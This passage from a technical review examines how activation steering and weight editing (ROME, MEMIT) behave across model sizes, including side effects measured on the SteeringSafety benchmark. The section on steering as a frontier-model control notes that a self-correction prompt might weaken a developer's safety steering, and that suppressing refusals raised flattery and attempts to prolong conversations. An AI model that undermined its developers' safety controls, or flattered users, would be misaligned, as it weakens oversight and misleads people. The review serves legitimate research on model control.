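A model can also become easier to steer one way and harder the other. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered seven models, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, to reply in a different language. The steering used directions that separated activations on English text from those on the same text in Chinese or Spanish, and it worked to some extent in all seven models.

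For most models, Srivastav tested many steering strengths at every layer and counted how many replies were mostly in the target language without heavy repetition. Between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5, the share of replies that met this standard fell from 29 to 7 percent when steering from English to Chinese, but rose from 52 to 83 percent when steering from Chinese to English. Between the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the share fell in both directions, from 15 to 14 percent toward Chinese and from 46 to 37 percent toward English.

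These percentages measure how much of the tested range worked, not how well the best setting worked. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen still switched completely to Chinese at some combination of layer and strength. A developer would probably notice the difference when reusing the smaller model's settings, but might never notice it after tuning them for the larger model. Srivastav tested only some layers of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen, which limits its use in this comparison.

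### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | What it steered | How it set the strength | Result as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, 7 to 70 billion | Refusal | From the average length of the example differences | Falls, mostly before 13 billion |
| Billa | Pythia, 160 million to 6.9 billion | 23 pairs of concepts | Raw vector | Rises unevenly |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | 24 concepts | Chosen for each model | No clear trend |
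| Srivastav | Qwen 3.5, 2 and 9 billion | Output language | Wide range of strengths | Depends on the direction |

Tan and colleagues found that steerability depends mostly on the behavior being steered. If so, the trend for refusal may not hold for other behaviors, and Ali and colleagues give the same caution about their own result. The Pythia and Qwen3 studies tested more targets, but a word like "Asia" is a much simpler target than a habit such as refusing.

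Chat training could also make larger models look harder to steer. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at all three sizes. They suspect that chat training had already brought the models close to maximum refusal. Measuring steering by changes in probability makes this problem worse. The same change in log-odds that raises the probability of refusal from 50 to 73 percent in one model would raise it only from 95 to 98 percent in a model that already refuses more often. If the larger Llama models started closer to 100 percent, steering would appear to weaken with size even if its internal effect stayed constant.

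The steering strength settings are an even more likely source of false trends. Ali and colleagues scaled their vectors to the differences between examples rather than to the length of each model's activations, so they may have steered some models more strongly than others. Billa used raw vectors and measured the probability of a single word, which are two of the choices that produced the misleading growth in Qwen3. However, Billa also searched for the best layer in each model, which removed part of the problem.

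The Qwen3 study deserves the most weight because its settings were chosen for each model and tested on other concepts. Its results make a strong decline in steering reliability with size unlikely for simple concepts, at least up to 14 billion parameters. The trend for complex behaviors in chat models is unknown.

Other ways of changing activations don't clearly avoid this variability. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and many models showed no improvement or got worse.

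### When a model recovers from steering

Most of these tests measure one word, one answer or a short reply. In a longer reply, a steered model can return to the original question, which McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain, for example, how to calculate a probability, and steered each reply toward an unrelated topic using an entry from a sparse autoencoder. For each entry, they adjusted the steering strength until the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average, so that all the models were disrupted by a similar amount at the start.

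In one reply, steering toward body positions made Llama-3.3-70B explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. Although the steering stayed active throughout, the model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 percent of steered replies. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, did so in less than 1 percent. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 replies. The result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, because steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors built from contrasting Wikipedia text gave a similar rate, 3.6 percent.

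McKenzie and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. Only one model recovered at a substantial rate, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did not. They also steered the largest model at layer 33 of 80, leaving it 47 layers in which to respond, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama at layer 19 of 32, leaving it 13. They counted only recoveries that the model announced in words, so a smaller model that drifted back to the question without comment would have counted as showing no resistance.

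The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart, because reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction. An unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B, given the beginning of an off-topic reply, restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model. About 95 percent of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

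It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after it restarts. Steered replies scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text to build on, and 30.4 when they continued from an on-topic passage written without steering. The text that followed the model's own restarts scored 54.5, even though the on-topic passages were equally long. Having relevant text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the correction provides better context than an ordinary passage, or because it activates some internal process that counters the steering.

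McKenzie and colleagues see their findings as consistent with the weaker effect in larger Llama 2 models, but this kind of recovery can't be the cause. The Llama 2 test measured a choice between two answers, so the models had no chance to start again. Successful recoveries in 3.8 percent of replies would also change an average very little.

### Steering as a control on frontier models

Size alone probably won't make steering ineffective in frontier models. It works in models with about 70 billion parameters, and Billa cites work at Anthropic in which directions for 171 emotion concepts influenced the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The layer and strength that work in a small model may not work in a large one, but the small model may still help identify promising concepts to steer. In Billa's tests, scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted which concepts would be easy to steer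 in Llama 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Each model then needs its own settings, and the developer should check them on data not used to choose them. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A setting passed if it still changed the behavior on new questions and kept losses on three ability tests within a limit. Only 37.5 percent of the settings passed with a limit of 1 percentage point, rising to 72.7 percent with a limit of 3 points. The usable range varied even between models of nearly the same size, and success on multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to free-form replies.

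Steering works better for some kinds of control than others. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering scored slightly higher than prompting at expressing personality traits, averaging 91 out of 100 against 88. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51 and prompting 89, perhaps because a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't easily supply biographical knowledge. Combining the two methods can also help. In the smaller Qwen 3.5, prompting produced Chinese replies in 83 percent of cases, steering in 90 percent, and both together in 95 percent.

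A steering vector that makes a model more honest on average may make it less honest on some prompts, possibly including the ones that matter most. Developers who use steering as a safety control should therefore report how often it fails or has the opposite effect, as Braun did.

Recovery from steering could become more common in frontier models. Many of them reason at length before answering, and models trained to reason often correct themselves as they go. If reading their own text triggers a restart, longer reasoning will give them more opportunities. Prompts can also encourage recovery. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, successful recoveries rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. A user might weaken a developer's safety steering with a similar instruction, but nobody has yet shown this, since the experiments steered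 toward irrelevant topics and not toward safer behavior. Anyone who plans to rely on steering should test it over long replies, including with prompts that tell the model to correct itself.

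## What else changes when a model is steered

A steering vector that reliably changes the intended behavior may still be unsafe if it also changes other behaviors. Three recent studies measured these off-target effects at more than one model size, and none found fewer in larger models. But the largest model in those comparisons has only 12 billion parameters.

### How to score side effects

Siu and colleagues built the SteeringSafety benchmark from 18 datasets that cover nine kinds of behavior: refusing harmful requests, giving stereotyped answers, agreeing with toxic statements, contradicting a supplied document, inventing facts, social behavior, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment. Social behavior includes flattering the user's opinions, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily.

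They compared five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. DIM, ACE and CAA use difference-of-means directions. DIM and ACE remove the direction from the activations, and CAA adds it. PCA and LAT add the direction along which the examples, or the differences between them, vary most.

Let *y* be the model's score on a dataset before steering, from 0 to 1, and *y*′ its score afterward. The benchmark has two measures:

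effectiveness = average of (*y*′ − *y*) / (1 − *y*) over the target behavior's datasets

entanglement = √(average of (*y*′ − *y*)² over all other datasets)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.5, while raising one from 0.40 to 0.45 counts as 0.08. Entanglement is the typical size of the unintended changes, or drift, and is not adjusted for how much change was possible.

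Suppose steering changes three other scores by +0.02, −0.10 and +0.05. The squared changes are 0.0004, 0.0100 and 0.0025. Their average is 0.0043, and its square root is about 0.066. The drop of 0.10 accounts for more than three quarters of the sum of squares, so this measure mostly reflects the largest changes. It also treats improvements and harms alike.

Random changes add to entanglement instead of canceling out. If steering flipped 5 percent of the answers on a 110-question test, with no tendency toward right or wrong answers, the score would typically move by about 2 points. On a 500-question test it would move by about 1 point. The social tests have about 110 prompts each and the reasoning tests have 450 to 500, so small entanglement values on either may be due to chance.

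### Social behavior drifts most and reasoning least

The table gives the drift in percentage points, combined across the three models and five methods. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

| Intended change | Social behavior | Moral judgment | Honesty | Hallucination | Bias | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
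| Less hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | – | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Less bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | – | 0.8 |

Suppressing refusals had the widest side effects. Flattery and attempts to prolong the conversation increased most consistently, and in some models moral judgment got worse by up to 26 percent. Across all the experiments, social behavior degraded by as much as 76 percent, while average drift in reasoning stayed below 2 percent.

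Part of this contrast may come from the answer formats. The reasoning questions required single-letter answers, while the social tests scored replies of up to 64 tokens, which leave more room for change. But the moral questions also required single-letter answers, and those still changed a lot.

Of the 858 scores that changed, 515 (60 percent) got worse. These declines account for 84 percent of the sum of squared changes, so they were typically larger than the improvements.

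The direction of a side effect often depended on the model. Steering against hallucination made Gemma's answers more politically left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning, and the shifts ranged from 28 percent leftward to 25 percent rightward. Related behaviors didn't always improve together. Two of the methods improved Llama's moral judgment but made its answers more biased.

### The same tests at three sizes

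Siu and colleagues repeated the standard tests on the Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for two of the goals, so a higher number means more of the intended change for each unit of drift. A negative number means steering made the target behavior worse.

| Method | Less hallucination: 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Less bias: 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
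|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.25 | 3.17 | 1.20 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 2.15 |
| CAA | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.24 | −0.23 | 1.46 | −0.05 |
| DIM | 1.20 | −1.89 | 0.49 | −2.75 | 0.54 | 6.88 |
| LAT | 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 3.53 | 3.34 | 8.37 |
| PCA | 2.15 | 2.29 | 0.58 | 2.46 | 0.82 | 5.31 |

The ranking of methods is only partly stable across sizes in these numbers, although Siu and colleagues describe it as stable. LAT was best against bias at every size, but DIM rose from last in the smallest model to second in the largest. PCA was best against hallucination in the smallest model and third in the largest. The order was steadier for suppressing refusals, and social behavior was the most sensitive to that intervention at all three sizes.

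The ratios don't show a common trend with size. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the ratio fell for all five methods when they steered against hallucination and rose for all five when they steered against bias. A ratio can change because steering achieves more or less of its goal, even if the drift stays the same. Steering hardly reduced invented facts in any of the Qwen models, so part of the hallucination score is one very small number divided by another.

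Siu and colleagues report no trend in total drift, only that its size varies with each model's starting scores. Their tests on long documents allow a rough check. Across the 25 combinations of method and goal that they ran at every model size, the root-mean-square change in accuracy works out to 1.5, 1.3 and 1.4 points from the smallest model to the largest. These changes are similar, but each amounts to only two or three answers out of 180. The smallest model also had little accuracy to lose, since its score of 26 percent on four-option questions was close to chance.

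The models' width grows only from 1,536 to 3,584 dimensions, so crowding theory predicts that the typical overlap between unrelated directions would fall by about a third. This drop is small compared with the differences between methods in the table, and the tests could easily miss it. Wu and colleagues also point out that each size of Qwen3 comes from a separate training run, so differences between sizes may not be due to size alone, and the same caution applies to the models here.

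The benchmark's design could also hide a trend with model size. It discards any steering setting that changes the model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount, which is sensible but limits general disturbance to the same level at every size. The three methods that add a direction also use the same few strengths in every model, without adjusting for the length of its activations.

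### Comparing drift at equal intended effect

Suppose steering makes a small model 20 points more honest with 6 points of drift, and a large model 5 points more honest with 3 points of drift. The large model drifts half as much, but its drift per point gained is twice as high. Dividing drift by gain only partly corrects for the difference in gains, because drift and gain may grow at different rates as steering gets stronger. It is better to steer both models to the same gain and then compare their drift.

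Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, come close to such a comparison. They tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, mostly for 500 simple concepts each. They scored from 0 to 2 how clearly the replies expressed the concept, and averaged 11 measures of lost fluency, ability and safety into a single score.

One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns a direction and varies the steering strength from token to token. It raised expression of the concept by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, which has more than four times as many parameters. The composite side effects were also nearly the same, at 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger.

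Because A-PSR acts on every layer, this comparison also avoids a problem that affects many of the others in the study. Methods that steer at a single layer used layer 20 in both models, which is 77 percent of the way through the smaller model but only 48 percent of the way through the larger one. However, gains on some of the 11 measures can offset losses on others, so the composite may hide differences in how the two models drifted.

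Ong and colleagues found more side effects in the larger of two models. In Gemma 3 4B, 33 percent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a reliable link, or about 22 side effects per steered behavior. In Gemma 3 12B, 49 percent did, or about 32 side effects per steered behavior. The measurements were about equally sensitive in both models, so better detection doesn't explain the gap.

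Stronger steering might explain why the larger Gemma had more links than the smaller one. The researchers steered each behavior as strongly as they could while keeping the text coherent, and the 12-billion-parameter model's text generally stayed coherent at higher settings. Braun expects stronger steering to raise the risk of changing unrelated features. Size is also not the only influence, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen had about as many links as the larger Gemma.

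### Five intended traits and one disposition

The agency study, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested a larger model but only one size. It steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78 percent of its tool calls were questions to the user.

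The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, of steering toward each of five traits at the same multiplier. The autonomy measure is whether the model completed a task without asking the user anything.

| Steered trait | Effect on its own measure | Effect on autonomy | Effect on number of other tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
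| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Every vector made the model ask less, including the one meant to make it more deferential. No vector affected its own trait more than it affected all the others. The study concludes from this that all five vectors mainly changed one disposition, which it calls agency.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. A model that does nothing also asks no questions, so it counts as autonomous. The persistence and risk-taking vectors mostly reduced questions without replacing them with other actions. The deference measure is the autonomy measure reversed. The case for a single disposition therefore rests mainly on the other three vectors, which did lead the model to act more.

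Those three vectors still produced different kinds of action. At their best settings, the autonomy vector led the model to run code in 48 percent of its tool calls, while the tool-use vector led it to search the web in 88 percent.

#### Is this crowding or shared representation?

Crowding seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the five vectors barely overlap. The largest cosine similarity between any two is 0.086. Most of the vectors act at different layers, which makes their directions hard to compare, but the two that share a layer also overlap little (−0.065). Different vectors could still lead to the same behavior if later layers combine their effects into one decision about whether to ask or act. That would be a shared representation, which a wider model could also have.

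Another possibility is that steering disrupted the model in a general way. All 35 steered conditions used vectors built for one of the traits, so the study can't show whether a strong push in a random direction would also have stopped the model from asking.

Ong and colleagues ran a small control in Gemma 3 4B, steering the model with random directions. Even at 7.5 times the usual strength, these changed behavior scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median reliable side effect of a real steering vector was at least 0.20. In the simplest theory of crowding, a random direction overlaps with unrelated features about as much as a feature's own direction does, so it should have caused similar side effects.

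Many links were also asymmetric. Steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with reliable effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like this. The overlap between two directions is the same whichever one a researcher steers along, so overlap alone can't produce these opposite effects.

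In each of the three models, a single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in side effects. It ranged from terse replies to longer ones that showed more initiative and explanation. The pattern's share was about the same in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma as in the 4-billion-parameter one, as we would expect if most side effects come from shared representations that extra width doesn't separate.

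Siu and colleagues instead suggest superposition as the likely cause of drift, but they present this as a hypothesis that their experiments don't test.

### Steering only some prompts

Conditional steering tries to reduce side effects by leaving most prompts alone. Researchers choose a condition vector *c* and a threshold *θ* using examples of prompts that do and don't need steering. When a new prompt arrives, the system compares its activations *h* with *c*:

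if cos(*h*, *c*) > *θ*, steer; otherwise, leave the activations unchanged

Some versions steer when the similarity is below the threshold. Either way, if steering causes 10 points of drift on another test and the gate opens on a tenth of that test's prompts, the drift should fall to about 1 point.

When Siu and colleagues removed their limit on how much steering could disturb ordinary text, steering worked better against refusals and hallucination, but drift often more than doubled. Adding a gate generally kept the stronger effect and reduced the drift. For refusals, drift fell almost to where it had been with the limit in place.

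The gate worked poorly for bias because the questions about bias resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so it opened too often. It also failed to prevent side effects when the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to stick to a supplied document. The model still became much more biased, made worse moral judgments and refused fewer harmful requests.

Even an accurate gate only limits which prompts the side effects can reach, without separating the behaviors inside the model. If a question triggers steering against hallucination, the reply may be more accurate but also more flattering. The benchmark wouldn't detect this, because it tests flattery on separate prompts, where the gate may stay closed. Its low drift scores for conditional steering are therefore better evidence that the gate opens on the right prompts than that steering has become more precise.

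Siu and colleagues didn't test conditional steering on the smaller Qwen models, so how it changes with model size is unknown. Larger models might distinguish kinds of prompts more clearly, which would make gates more accurate even if steering itself stayed just as entangled.

### Selective control of frontier models

Size alone does not protect a model from the side effects of steering, so developers who steer a frontier model should test its behavior as well as its abilities. Steering can change a model's social behavior a great deal while leaving nearly all its reasoning skill intact, so standard math and science questions would miss the worst changes.

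Testing only in English can also miss some side effects of steering. In Gemma 2 2B, Yang and colleagues found that a difference-of-means vector expressed its concept about equally well in English and in four other languages. But steering lowered how well replies addressed the user's request by 0.61 points out of 2 in the other languages, compared with 0.27 in English.

Some side effects of steering can be predicted before anyone steers the model. Ong and colleagues ran the unsteered model on ordinary text to learn how activations at one layer relate to those at a later layer, and trained a classifier for each behavior at the later layer. They then estimated how a steering vector would shift the later activations and which behaviors would change as a result. For the largest predicted effects, they got the direction of change right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent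 for always guessing the more common direction. These predictions can help researchers decide which side effects to test for, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests.

Prompting is worth trying first. Yang and colleagues found that, in both Gemma models, every activation-steering method that expressed a concept more strongly than a good prompt also had greater side effects. Steering may be the better choice when a prompt's effect is too weak, because it lets a developer adjust the strength continuously and reach stronger effects.

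Prompts also seem to work better than steering vectors for narrow targets. Xu, Xu and colleagues (*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, 2026) steered models toward broad goals, such as expressing autonomy, and toward exact requirements, such as using the word "self-authored". In Gemma 2 9B, difference-of-means vectors averaged 2.76 out of 4 on the broad goals and 0.07 on the exact requirements, while prompts scored around 3 on both. A developer using such a vector may find it easy to make a model act more independently, but hard to make it run code without asking while still asking before it deletes a file.

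Adding a second vector to correct the first one's side effects may not help much. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared several ways of combining vectors and found that, with each, adding more vectors weakened the intended traits and made the text less coherent.

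## Are weight edits more specific in larger models

There is little evidence that weight edits are more specific in larger models. Unlike steering, a weight edit permanently changes the model, usually to replace one fact. A good edit is specific, meaning it leaves unrelated facts and abilities unchanged (many papers call this locality). The best results come from changes in method, and recent methods can make thousands of edits to a model with up to 72 billion parameters without ruining its general abilities.

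### How ROME edits one fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022. It treats the feed-forward network, or MLP, in a transformer layer as a store of facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual picture in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. The first of the MLP's two main matrices produces a vector called a key, *k*. The second, *W*, turns the key into a value, *v* = *Wk*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. For facts about the Louvre, the key is the one the model computes at the last token of the name.

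To make the model say that the Louvre is in Rome, ROME keeps the key and searches for a new value *v*\* that makes "Rome" the likely answer. It then needs a change Δ for which (*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*\*. Many changes would do, so ROME picks the one that least disturbs the values of a large sample of other keys. If the columns of *K*₀ are those keys, *C* = *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, and *r* = *v*\* − *Wk* is the required change in value, the solution is

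Δ = *r* (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

This is a column multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. It can only add multiples of *r* to the layer's output. For a different fact with the key *k*′, the value changes by

Δ*k*′ = *r* × (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*′) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The fraction is the overlap between the two keys divided by the edited key's overlap with itself. The factor *C*⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many other keys share. If the fraction is zero, the other fact does not change, and if it is one half, the other fact receives half of the edit.

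Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and the first number of a value stands for Paris and the second for Rome. The Louvre has the key (1, 0), the Eiffel Tower has the key (0.6, 0.8), and both have the value (1, 0). Moving the Louvre to Rome requires *r* = (−1, 1). If *C* weights all directions equally, the fraction for the Eiffel Tower is 0.6, so its value changes by (−0.6, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.6). The model now also places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A third fact with the key (0, 1) doesn't change.

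If the Eiffel Tower's key dominates the sample in *K*₀, ROME protects it almost completely. The row in Δ becomes (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0), and the Eiffel Tower's share of the edit is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But with only two dimensions, this protection changes the third fact by −0.75*r*, whereas the first version left it unchanged.

Real keys have thousands of numbers, one for each neuron inside the MLP, so an edit has much more room to avoid other facts. Like random feature directions, two random keys with *d* numbers overlap by about 1/√*d*, so an edit should leak less between unrelated facts in a larger model. However, the keys for related facts, such as those about the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower, may overlap because the model represents both as Paris landmarks, and extra neurons needn't change that.

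Some overlap is also useful, because a rephrased question can produce a slightly different key, and the edit applies to it only to the extent that the two keys overlap. *ALOE* (2026) reports a tradeoff between editing methods that work on rephrased questions and those that leave unrelated answers unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, ROME succeeded with rephrased questions, but its locality was at most 0.20, where 1 means that no unrelated answer changed. The paper's own method kept locality at 0.98 or higher, but only 22 to 47 percent of its edits worked on rephrased questions.

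### How MEMIT makes many edits at once

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues also introduced in 2022, handles many facts together. The edited keys form the columns of a matrix *K*, and the required changes in value form the columns of *R*. MEMIT minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on the new facts (weight *λ*₁) and on the old ones (weight *λ*₂), which gives

Δ = *λ*₁*RK*ᵀ(*λ*₁*KK*ᵀ + *λ*₂*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ)⁻¹

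As *λ*₁ grows without limit, the new facts must hold exactly, and for a single fact the formula reduces to ROME's. At ordinary settings, MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones and fits neither exactly.

MEMIT also spreads its edits across several neighboring layers, such as layers 4 to 8 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It calculates the total change needed at the last of these layers, then edits the layers in order. With five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the change, the second a quarter of what is still missing, and so on. No single matrix has to change much, and two facts whose keys overlap in one layer may overlap less in another.

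### Why early tests flattered these methods

The standard test, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements to edit into a model, for example that the French actress Danielle Darrieux was a native speaker of English. After each edit, researchers ask the model the same question about similar subjects, such as Montesquieu. The edit counts as specific if the model still assigns "French" a higher probability than "English".

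*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) pointed out two gaps in this test. The questions never mention the edited subject, and the score ignores every word except the old and new answers. In the paper's example, ROME was used to move the Louvre to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. Mentioning the Louvre then also led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and it made related words such as "Vatican" more likely. The formula suggests this happens because the edit takes effect whenever the model computes the Louvre's key, whatever the rest of the text is about, and later layers can carry the new value into other answers.

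Their improved test, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each question: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". On the original test, ROME and MEMIT scored within 4 percentage points of the unedited models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CounterFact+, with one edit at a time. The fine-tuning baseline adjusts a single layer and limits how much any weight can change.

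| Model | Parameters | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 46 | 21 | 11 | not tested |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 52 | 38 | 14 | 32 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 63 | 54 | 33 | 40 |

Unedited models also score lower on the new test, probably because having "English" in the prompt makes them more likely to repeat it. But scores drop far more for models edited with ROME or MEMIT, and plain fine-tuning, which had looked less specific than these methods on the original test, is more specific on the new one.

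### What the 2023 and 2024 studies found about size

Every method in the table scores higher in larger models, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues called preliminary evidence that specificity improves with size. They also noted that the unedited models improve, so part of the trend doesn't come from editing. The trend is much weaker when each edited model is compared with its unedited version. ROME lowers the score by 35, 38 and 30 points from the smallest model to the largest, and MEMIT lowers it by 20 points in GPT-2 XL and 23 in GPT-J. Only fine-tuning improves steadily with size, lowering the score by 25, 14 and 9 points.

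The second measure is less exposed to this problem because it compares each edited model with its own unedited version. It uses KL divergence to measure how much the two models' probabilities for the next word differ. On CounterFact+, the divergence again fell steadily with model size for fine-tuning. For ROME it rose by a third and then fell below its starting level, and for MEMIT it rose by a tenth. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-J comes from a different developer than the two GPT-2 models.

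In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a better set of models, six Pythia sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the models' general abilities after 10, 50 and 100 edits in a row. They concluded that larger models degrade more slowly under ROME, but that size makes no difference under MEMIT or the related method PMET.

The published scores only weakly support the conclusion about ROME. After ten edits, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, was zero in the two smallest models, 25 and 23 percent in the 1- and 2.8-billion-parameter models, but only 2 to 3 percent in the two largest. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, ten edits reduced scores to almost zero at every model size.

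Pythia models are also a poor choice for detecting subtle damage. Even before editing, they scored 24 to 28 percent on MMLU, where random guessing among four options gives 25 percent. A score of zero means the model no longer produced usable answers, so the test can detect a breakdown but not a gradual loss of knowledge. MEMIT's scores barely changed at any model size, perhaps only because these models had little knowledge to lose. Its results for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models are identical to the last digit, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

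A third early study, *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models can reason with edited facts. It edited false facts into Tülu models, which are Llama models trained to follow instructions, and posed questions that required comparing, sorting or counting. It then measured how often a previously correct answer changed to the one the new facts implied. The table gives that percentage when the models reasoned step by step.

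| Model size | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.3 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| 13 billion | 44.7 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| 33 billion | 54.8 | 12.5 | not tested |

Larger models were much better at using facts in the prompt, but not at using facts that fine-tuning had put into their weights. MEMIT also damaged reasoning. Before editing, 87 percent of the smaller model's explanations and 90 percent of the larger one's supported their final answers. After MEMIT, about 15 percent of each model's did. The researchers concluded that size gives no advantage in editing, but they tested MEMIT on only two sizes because the largest model didn't fit in their computers' memory.

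All three studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their models are old and mostly small, and researchers have since found that some of the damage came from avoidable mistakes in how the methods combined many edits.

### From one edit to thousands

CounterFact+ tests each edit separately, restoring the model in between, but a company that keeps a model's facts up to date needs its edits to accumulate. A method that looks safe after one edit can ruin a model after a hundred. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Li and colleagues found that ROME lowered MMLU accuracy from 46 percent to 44 after 20 edits, 27 after 50 and nearly zero after 100. MEMIT caused little loss after 100 edits but reduced accuracy to zero by 500. PMET caused almost no loss in Llama 2 after 1,000 edits but broke the similarly sized Mistral 7B within 20, so other differences between models can matter far more than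 size.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the damage to how much the weights can grow. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT normally protect the original facts but not earlier edits, so each edit can add about as much to the weights as the last one, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of edits, *t*. Newer methods also protect the keys of all earlier edits. Each edit adds to this protected set and restricts the next one more, so the *t*-th edit changes the weights by at most an amount proportional to 1/*t*. Summed over all *t* edits, this limit grows only as the logarithm of *t*.

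Their own method updates the weights so that, after each edit, they match what MEMIT would produce by solving for all the edits so far together, starting from the original model. The growth then stays below a fixed limit. These are worst-case limits, and the equivalence is exact only if the edited layers don't affect one another. Still, the methods ranked in the same order in experiments with 10,000 edits.

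After all 10,000 CounterFact edits with this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91 percent of them. Its MMLU accuracy was 70.5 percent, compared with 72.5 after the first 1,000. But locality was only 11 percent after 1,000 edits and 9 percent after 10,000, meaning that the edits had changed most answers to CounterFact's related questions. Scores on general tests hardly changed, so a model can keep its general abilities even when its edits are very unspecific.

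#### Small changes in weak directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer another explanation for the damage. They collect a layer's activations on *n* inputs and find the directions along which these vary most and least. The singular value *σ* measures the strength of the variation, and *σ*/√*n* is the typical size of the signal in that direction. If an edit moves the activations by *c* along a direction, the relative change is

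*R* = √*n* |*c*| / *σ*

An edit that shifts a signal by 0.01 changes a signal of size 1 by 1 percent, but a signal of size 0.001 by ten times its size. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 40 million times the smallest, so almost any edit will overwhelm the weakest signals. The distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits if they shift signals in the same direction, but only with the square root of that number if the directions are random.

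A large relative change does harm only if later layers use the direction, and Ren and colleagues don't claim that later layers do. The smallest singular values could be rounding errors, since 32-bit arithmetic produces errors of about that size. In sequences of ROME edits, larger relative changes went with lower locality (a rank correlation of −0.91), but relative changes grow and locality falls as edits accumulate, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. AlphaEdit, which confines changes to directions that the protected keys barely use, showed no correlation. Ren and colleagues describe their theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

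The same very weak directions were found in models of several sizes and families. If the theory is right, a larger model would not automatically be safer, because it has weak directions too. In the experiments, which included 13- and 14-billion-parameter models, most methods that change weights broke down over long sequences of edits.

### Edits in models above 30 billion parameters

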